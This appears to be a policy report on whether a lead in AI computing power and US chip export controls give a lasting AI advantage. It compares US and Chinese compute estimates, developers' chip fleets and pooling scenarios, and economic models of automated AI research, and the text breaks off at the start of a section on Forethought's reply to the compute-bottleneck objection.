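# Computing power and export controls as sources of a lasting lead in AI

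## The argument that more computing power gives a lasting lead

Developers of modern AI systems own or rent very large numbers of specialised chips to run them. Many officials, researchers and AI companies believe that a country or company with far more of this computing power than its rivals will stay ahead in AI, even if the rivals learn its methods. This belief has shaped American policy since October 2022, when the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Critics reply that better methods, copying and home-grown chips will erode the advantage over time. The dispute matters most if AI systems come to do most AI research and progress speeds up, because a lead of some months could then be very important.

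### What AI chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it means doing an enormous number of multiplications and additions with them. AI chips carry out many of these operations at once. Researchers began using graphics processors for this purpose around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and today's AI chips grew out of that work. People in the field call the computing power available for AI "compute". They usually measure it against the Nvidia H100, a chip with a peak speed of about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. They count any mix of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

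To train a model, a developer has it predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this across a huge body of data. The error falls in a regular way as the model, the data and the compute grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. These are power laws, so each doubling of compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Ten times the compute therefore does not make a model ten times better, and comparisons between developers depend more on the ratio of their compute than on the absolute difference.

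The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small share of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that such runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent, with wide error bars. Most of the rest goes to experiments: trial runs at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, and unreleased models.

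Deployment, or running finished models for customers, also needs chips because every answer requires computation. Its share of compute spending varies by company and year. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deployment made up less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

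The newest use of computing power is running copies of a model as AI researchers that write code and carry out research inside the company. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research compute during one week in July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking this figure, because if internal use of models grows faster than use by customers, AI is probably taking over more of the research.

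All four uses compete for the same chips. A chip serving a customer cannot test a research idea at the same time, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) builds its model of a leading lab around that competition. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, though. The same paper cites a warning in Anthropic's securities filing that the company could be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs if those needs change.

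### Stock, flow and effective compute

An actor's compute stock is all the working AI chips it can use, weighted by their computing power. Its compute flow is what it adds to that stock in a given period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, put the world's stock at around 20 million H100e and estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the operational total at the end of 2025. The actor that uses chips isn't always the one that owns them. SpaceX, for instance, rents part of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

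The flow of new chips deserves as much attention as the existing stock because the stock is so young. *AI in 2030*, a set of trend projections by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts growth in the installed capacity of leading AI chips at 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply more than half of the total (1.3 ÷ 2.3, or 57 percent). An actor that stopped receiving new chips would see its share of the world's stock fall by more than half within a year, even if none of its old chips failed. Spending by the leading developers has grown faster still. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

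Chips are only half of the account. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates two ways to make AI more capable: spend more compute, or find algorithms that use it more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

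If a leader has eight times as many chips as a follower and methods that are twice as efficient, it has sixteen times the effective compute. If all its methods then leak to the follower, it still has eight times the effective compute because of its chips. To catch up through methods alone, the follower would need algorithms eight times as efficient as the leader's and would have to stop the leader from copying them. Most of the case for a lasting compute lead depends on this arithmetic, which is simplified because it treats efficiency as a single number that holds at every scale.

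### What makes a lead durable

A lead is most naturally measured in time. A time-equivalent lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. This gap can stay the same for years, with the follower never catching up, because the leader also keeps improving. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, puts American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and suggests that tighter policy might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

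A lead is durable, in the sense used here, if the follower's catch-up time is long compared with the period that matters. It need not be permanent. If the leader is 18 months ahead and the contest is decided within nine months, the follower will not reach even the leader's starting capability until well after the outcome is settled. In a contest that lasts twenty years, the same lead is little more than a head start.

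The short decisive period is usually thought to be a takeoff, in which AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes much faster. Claude already "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That is well under half, and the figure depends on how Anthropic defines leading a piece of work.

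### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows, with the condition under which each step would fail.

1. Capability depends on compute: a developer with more of it can build better models, test more ideas and run more copies. This is false if the abilities that decide the contest come from small specialised systems, or from insights that take few chips to find and use.
2. One side has much more compute than the other. A full count that included rented, smuggled and home-made chips could refute this by showing rough parity, and so could evidence that the larger side had spread its chips over so many projects that none was ahead.
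3. The side with less cannot obtain much more quickly. It fails if the follower can buy, rent, smuggle or manufacture enough chips before the decisive period ends.
4. Leaked or improved algorithms do not cancel the difference. They would cancel it if a follower could use them to match the leader's important capabilities with the chips it already has.
5. The decisive period is short. If a follower that arrives late can still undo what the leader gained, the period was not decisive, and the lead bought less than it seemed to.

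The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about one chance in three. But they are not really independent, because a shorter decisive period makes it easier to believe that the follower cannot find chips in time. A new chip industry that takes eight years to build would come too late for a two-year contest but could be formidable in a twenty-year one. The size of the present gap is a matter of counting, while the role of compute, the effect of algorithms and the length of the decisive period are harder disagreements to resolve.

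The historical record supports the argument on the role of compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months, and that developers kept paying for it because the investment reliably improved their models. *AI in 2030* treats compute as the main driver of progress, with algorithms mattering mainly where they allow developers to use more compute. It also acknowledges that this is a key uncertainty, and that capabilities could advance faster than it predicts if compute is not the bottleneck.

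Gupta and Reddie (2026) also challenge the premise in *The LLM Mirage*, arguing that training compute is a poor guide to military danger. They point to Ukrainian forces using models that are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and run on modest hardware. This is a serious problem for any rule that uses compute to identify dangerous systems. It is a weaker objection to the claim about a lasting lead, which concerns general research ability, because a small model that recognises targets does not speed up AI research.

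Both sides accept that experiments absorb most research compute, but they disagree about what this means for progress in algorithms. Anthropic argues that the leader's advantage compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which turn up more efficient algorithms, and that this effect strengthens as models do more of the research. Denain and Wu point out that the opposite may happen. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip much of the search and reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. Such a company should devote a larger share of its research compute to final training. MiniMax does but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly call three data points inconclusive. Anthropic explains why the advantage would compound but does not measure how strong the effect is. It also sells models in competition with Chinese developers,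 so it stands to gain from the controls it recommends.

Anthropic's paper also gives a mixed account of the length of the period. It warns that time to set the terms of the competition is limited and that the chance to secure a large lead may soon pass, but it also objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won. These claims are consistent only if an early lead shapes the later contest in ways that a follower cannot easily reverse. As an example, the paper says that whoever builds the most advanced systems will set the rules and norms for their use, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

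### Why governments look to chips

In 2020 the scholar Ben Buchanan, later a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, argued that governments can affect who holds computing power. His report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. These three inputs make up the "AI triad". In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an essay for Foreign Affairs that summer, Buchanan argued that policymakers were preoccupied with data and algorithms, where China did well, and neglected computing power, where the United States and its allies had a structural advantage.

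Sastry and colleagues later distinguished compute from data and algorithms. Chips are physical, and their owner can exclude everyone else from using them. Once published, data and algorithms can spread at almost no cost, without the original holder losing them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Secrecy helps for a time, but a thief needs only a copy of an algorithm. Stealing a data center's worth of compute requires moving the hardware or keeping up an intrusion that its owner can detect and end.

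Chips are also easy to count, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, although an owner could conceal it underground or inside another industrial site. A handful of firms dominate the main steps in making the most advanced chips, which gives a few governments control over the supply. The United States has used this control to restrict exports of both the chips and the machines that make them.

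Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that hires one deprives its rivals of that person's time, so talent is more like compute than like data. But nobody has a good measure of talent, people take what they know from one employer to the next, and free countries tightly limit the state's power to direct where people work. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* used a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to suggest that talent probably constrained most of them more than compute did. However, most AI researchers do not build the largest models, and the argument for a compute lead is about the few organisations that do.

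These properties show that a government can act on compute, but not that compute decides who leads. Gupta and Reddie are right that being easy to control can make compute look more important than it is. Buchanan's 2020 essay already cautions that controls on chips might bring diminishing returns and help China build its own industry in the long run, so it judges limits on chip-making equipment more promising. In late 2025, after helping to put the controls in place, Buchanan told ChinaTalk, a policy podcast, that the best defence of a compute lead is that it "buys us time", and that a country gets no credit for time it wastes.

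## How much compute each country and each developer has

A "compute lead" can mean a lead in a country's total compute, in a company's total, or in the amount one frontier project can use for its own research. The first and last of these differ by more than a factor of ten. The United States had roughly 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. Google, probably the largest single owner of AI chips, had about 5 million, of which about 3.4 million were operating. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million, perhaps 1 million of them for research. The Google figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which describes the evidence for the research figure as weak. The ratio between two countries' totals can therefore be very different from the ratio between their best projects.

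### National totals

Epoch AI bases its world total on the sales of five large chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million H100e. Buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million H100e were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database omits smaller designers. This has little effect on the world total but somewhat more on the total for China, where about ten smaller firms had supplied some 200,000 H100e.

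The newest method of dividing the total by country uses customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, joining processor and memory into one unit, so trade data can show where the chips go next. Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of China's own production and found that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China (*Geopolitics of AI*). The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip is little more than half as fast as the world average.

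*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older catalogue of large AI clusters, attributed 75 percent of the computing performance it covered to the United States and 15 percent to China. China's share appears to have fallen since then, but the change in method may explain this. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on clusters, caution that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Customs records may also be incomplete, because smugglers try to keep their shipments out of them.

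In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100e of chips at home and abroad, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total consists of about 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 from Chinese makers and 1,026,000 in data centers abroad that Chinese firms can reach remotely. The remote figure is the least certain. It comes from a simulation that starts with known projects, such as a cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and scales the result up to account for undiscovered access.

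Without the remote chips, Zakaria's count falls to about 1.8 million, or 9 percent of the world total, close to the customs-based figure of 10 percent. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria took the numbers for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI.

Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance would need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so Corvino divided by 55 percent to get 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, under installation, in reserve or between jobs, which raises the estimate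 to 2.8 million.

The match is weak confirmation, though it is striking given that the two authors compared notes only after finishing. Corvino's last step multiplies the result by five, based on a guess of 20 percent. A guess of 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and a guess of 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

The national ratio therefore depends on what one counts. The United States has about seven times China's compute by location, according to the customs data, and a little over five times by access (15 million against 2.8 million). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), by Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought, uses a ratio of nine to one and treats this lead as America's main advantage over China. None of these ratios is close to parity, which supports the second premise of the argument at the level of nations.

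Absolute compute figures go out of date quickly because world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the TPUs it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That is more than Zakaria's estimate of all the AI compute in China a few months earlier.

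### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI's H100e figures compare chips by their advertised peak speed on 8-bit numbers. For an H100, this is 1,979 trillion operations a second, about twice its speed on 16-bit numbers. The figures don't account for how fast data reach the processor, how fast chips exchange results, how often chips fail or how good their software is.

These omissions can make China look weaker than it is. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules. It has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory feeds data to the processor. A processor running a model for users spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the H20 is arguably better at this work than the H100. Yet the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100e. If each counted as a full H100 for serving users,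 China's stock for that purpose would be about 1.3 million H100e larger.

More often the unit flatters China. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, in a few tightly connected data centers. The other has about 7 million, nearly all of them older or weaker. The second country loses time in two places:

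- Memory is slower. Huawei's Ascend 910C moves 3.2 terabytes a second, against 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell generation.
- More data must travel between chips. Eight Blackwell chips together draw 64 terabytes a second from their own memories but can exchange only 14.4 with each other. A fleet of weaker chips has to split a model into more pieces and so depends more on the slow links.

Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed again, and an 8-bit yardstick gives them no credit for it.

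ChinaTalk concludes that the second country could not train the next generation of frontier models. Its reasoning does not support a conclusion that strong, because slow links make a training run longer and more expensive well before they make it impossible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this claim is technically plausible. If it is true, a large cluster of domestic chips can do serious training, at a cost that the H100e figure does not show.

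Software and repair problems also reduce the compute China can use. The programs that developers need to use Chinese chips are bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and Zakaria's count does not subtract chips that have burned out. These problems matter more now that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* noted, although that comparison uses rated speeds that the chips may not reach in practice.

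The H100e is also becoming a less accurate measure of new American chip fleets. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the newest chips go to the United States, while official H20 sales to China stopped in April 2025. The H100e ratio therefore probably understates the American advantage in serving models by a growing amount.

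### What the leading developers use

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs, mostly from these companies, so a list of owners would leave them out.

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave rough estimates of how much compute each company used: about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, probably over 1 million for Anthropic, and 600,000 to 700,000 for Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. In September, Epoch AI replaced these with fuller figures for December 2025.

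| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts for its data centers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo that put it at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and an estimate of the lab's share |
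| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of its Colossus data centers in Memphis |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. Epoch AI calculated how many chips of each generation 1.9 gigawatts could power, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. OpenAI's memo to its investors implied that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic spent only about 42 percent as much on cloud compute that year. Late growth and cheaper chips could explain the difference, as could an error in the memo, since OpenAI was writing about a competitor. For DeepMind and Meta's lab, it is hard to separate the compute used for frontier AI from their parent companies' other uses of the same chips, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

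The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the chips in operation if installation takes three months. Even if installation took six months, the share would be only about half. Recommendation systems, smaller developers, cloud customers, and work in fields such as biology and robotics use the rest.

Developers use only part of their compute for research. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and training, with about 900,000 H100e going to the latter. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, which would mean at least 600,000 H100e. So even the projects with the most compute used only around 6 percent of the world's working AI chips for their own research.

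### Why the leaders' share is rising

OpenAI's computing power about quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total about tripled in 2025. Anthropic started with less, but its computing power probably grew faster, from the equivalent of about 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later.

The main cause is revenue. Anthropic's annualised sales rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Cloud companies were raising their investment by only about 70 percent a year. Chip factories also cannot raise output quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on new data centers in 2026. When supply is short, chips tend to go to the customers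 who can pay most. For example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center of about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for its own models, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Well before then, their growth would have to slow to the pace of chip production, unless production sped up a great deal. So the market is already concentrating American compute, but in several rival companies and only while their revenue keeps growing.

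### How pooling could shrink the gap

A country with less compute can also concentrate it in one project. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, considers what would happen if China did this and the United States did not. The essay estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and it projects that these shares will hold through 2027. If China put two-thirds of its chips into a national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world total, while the leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent. The American lead would then be 1.5 to 2 times, compared with five times between the two countries as a whole.

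The general rule is simple:

project ratio = national ratio × (leading US project's share of US compute ÷ leading Chinese project's share of Chinese compute)

In the essay, the leading American developer controls 20 to 27 percent of its country's compute, and the Chinese project controls 67 percent of China's. If the United States has 5 times as much compute as China, the American developer has about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project.

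Later data support the essay's figure for the leading American developer. OpenAI had about 11 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If its compute grew a third faster than the world total for two years, its share would reach 19 percent at the end of 2027. The essay's figure for China now looks high, at least for chips inside the country. The table applies the same rule to the customs-based shares of 72 and 10 percent.

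| Case | Leading US project, share of world | Leading Chinese project, share of world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay: China pools two thirds, the US does not | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 |
| Customs-based shares: China pools two thirds, the US does not | 15–20% | 6.7% | 2.2–3 |
| Customs-based shares: China pools half, the US does not | 15–20% | 5% | 3–4 |
| Customs-based shares: both pool two thirds | 48% | 6.7% | 7.2 |

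If China could also pool the chips it can access abroad, its two-thirds share would be about 9 percent of the world total, and the ratio would fall back to roughly the range given in the essay.

Some of this concentration may exist already. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, while the United States has nine times as much as China. By the rule above, the Chinese lab's share of its country's compute must be about 2.6 times the American lab's share of its own. A national project would then gain less from merging companies than it would if compute had been spread widely among them.

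### Whether China could pool its chips

The AI Futures Project assumes that China centralises almost all of its compute, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027, while the United States centralises hardly any of its own. It describes these assumptions as conservative. Each step would face practical obstacles.

Mixed hardware is a large obstacle to a single giant training run, because the fast chips must wait for the slow ones at each step. By Zakaria's count, about a third of China's compute comes from Chinese makers, chiefly Huawei but also about ten other firms, and another third is abroad. The rest is divided between legal imports and smuggled chips of several generations. Most research experiments are much smaller than a final training run, so a project that pooled these chips could run thousands of experiments separately, each on a cluster of one chip type. It could also use the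 H20s to serve users and keep its best chips for training. Pooling would therefore help China more with testing ideas than with building the largest model.

The distance between data centers also matters. China has opened a test network that links 40 cities, and its operators claim 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. The English-language source for that figure is Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by an infrastructure vendor, and it is weak evidence that the network could train a frontier model. Without such a network, China would need very large sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* profile. A project with 2 million H100e, a tenth of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, would need about 25 sites of that size.

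Chinese firms could lose legal access to the chips they use abroad, because foreign companies own many of the data centers and the US government can put pressure on those companies. A new American rule aims to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips in this way, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad*. This risk is more serious than the signal delay between China and Malaysia, which hardly matters if a whole training run takes place inside one Malaysian data center. Zakaria had cited such delays in doubting that Chinese firms could use chips abroad for large training runs. If China lost all remote access, two thirds of the remainder would be about 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025.

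Existing uses and political will are harder to judge. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent compete fiercely and need their chips for paying customers, and ChinaTalk expects that competition to make it hard to concentrate chips in one project. The Chinese state could order the companies to hand over capacity, but doing so would sacrifice some of the products and revenue that now pay for new chips. If Corvino is right that most of the fleet is idle at any given moment, a national project could start with those chips and disrupt much less.

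### What American pooling would do

If both countries pooled the same fraction of their chips, the project ratio would return to the national ratio, which is five to one on the essay's figures and about seven to one on the customs data. Smaller steps would also have large effects. Combined, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets would have had about 18 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and the fleets of all five leading developers would have had 38 percent. Compared with a Chinese project that had 10 percent, they would have had 1.8 and 3.8 times as much compute.

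The United States would face some of the same obstacles to pooling compute. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia chips, Google on its own TPUs, and Anthropic on a mixture in which Amazon's Trainium chips probably accounted for about half of the power capacity in 2025. Researchers would have to adapt their code to move freely between these chips. The companies are also rivals with separate owners, long leases and, in OpenAI's case, around a billion users. But the Colossus deal moved about 300,000 H100e from one competitor to another through an ordinary contract. A company can also concentrate its own compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have nearly doubled its research compute by shifting all its chips from serving users to research, though it would have given up the revenue that pays for them.

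Pooling adds proportionally more to a project that starts with a smaller share of its country's chips. A Chinese project that already has two thirds of the country's chips can grow by only half through further pooling, while an American project with a fifth of its country's chips could grow fivefold. The remaining American chips help only if the companies or the government can draw on them before the decisive period ends. Parrack argues that America's compute advantage gives it room to develop AI more slowly, but lists as the first objection that China might pool its compute and the United States might be unable to.

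## Compute as the size of an automated research workforce

A developer that doubles its chips today can run larger experiments and serve more customers, but it gains no researchers. Once a model can do a researcher's work, the developer can run as many copies of it as its chips support, so ten times as many chips means ten times as many researchers. Research will not go ten times as fast, though, because large teams duplicate work and every researcher needs chips to test ideas on.

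### From chips to copies

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations, for each weight in use. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and engineers call these the active parameters. The number of copies a developer can run is then:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters) ÷ tokens per second per copy

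Suppose a developer has the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 20 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips produce 100 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model works at 100 tokens a second, the developer can run a million copies, while a rival with a tenth of the chips can run 100,000. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 17 times as many chips as the developer in this example.

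The formula also implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run as many copies if it built an equally good model with a tenth of the active parameters.

Memory speed is a limit as well as arithmetic speed. Dean (2025) therefore counted memory bandwidth instead of operations in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. Dean imagined 1,000 specialised chips from 2027, with the combined arithmetic speed of 100,000 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If the developer fits as many copies into memory as possible, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. The developer can instead spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but the chips produce 93 percent fewer tokens in total.

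For the same chips and model, the operations formula with 20 percent utilisation gives about 22,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, a twentieth of Dean's number. Dean assumed 4-bit numbers, which chips process faster, and 440,000 copies would need nearly all of the chips' 4-bit speed. Any single count of copies could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The ratio between the counts for two developers with similar chips is more reliable, because the same errors affect both.

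A copy is also worth less than a researcher if it can do only part of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better AI technology: it increases the research work each chip can do, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the paper's model, the tasks are complements, so if people must still do 5 percent of them, the speed of those people limits the progress of even a million copies. More chips add copies, but shrinking the human share requires more capable models.

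### The parallelisation penalty

When ten times as many researchers work at once, several will try the same idea, and many will wait for a result that someone else has to produce first. Economists represent this by raising research effort to a power, λ, of no more than 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes such a penalty in its model but does not estimate its size. For example, if λ were 0.4, ten times the effort would give 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the progress. If λ were 0.7, it would give about 5 times.

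Smaller advantages shrink in the same way. If a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, the same two exponents imply that it progresses 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast.

Copies of one model could duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they have had the same training and are likely to come up with the same ideas, but they can also read each other's notes in seconds. Nobody has measured λ for such a workforce. The duplication penalty applies to adding copies, not to making each one faster. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast gets through a chain of dependent steps sooner, unless each step has to wait for an experiment. But adding copies takes far fewer chips than adding speed, as Dean's numbers show.

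### How far thinking can replace experiments

Developers find out whether a new training method works mostly by trying it. If the number of copies rises a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stay the same, most of the copies may have nothing to test their ideas on. How serious this is depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithms improve as:

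rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether ideas get harder or easier to find as algorithms improve. K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, meaning human researchers plus AI copies. Better algorithms allow more copies to run on the same chips, so A also raises L, and this is the feedback that could drive a takeoff. The function F combines the two inputs:

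F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a lab shifts its mix of chips and researchers when their relative price changes. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to chips, compute per researcher rises by σ percent. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab with enough researchers can keep speeding up with a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed number of chips limits progress however many researchers the lab adds.

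The table gives the speed-up from more labour when experiment compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs and no parallelisation penalty.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

A tenfold increase in labour gives a range of only 1.8 to 3.2. The value of σ becomes decisive when AI multiplies research labour by hundreds or thousands.

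Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected wages, headcounts and chip rental prices, and looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour looked highly substitutable. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

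The two estimates conflict because compute became cheaper while frontier models grew. As the price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages, labs bought more of it, as they would if compute could substitute for staff. But models grew so much that an experiment near the frontier still became more expensive relative to wages. Labs spent more on these experiments anyway, which is what they would do if they could not do without them.

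The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the frontier version, this assumption puts the same variable on both sides of the equation, which partly explains the close statistical fit. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true share changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the people or twice the chips. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, also recommend experiments because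 they consider the data behind the existing debate less reliable than most people realise.

### Forethought's answer to the bottleneck objection

Epoch AI had earlier used an estimate from one study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. At about that value, unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which asks whether AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without new chips.

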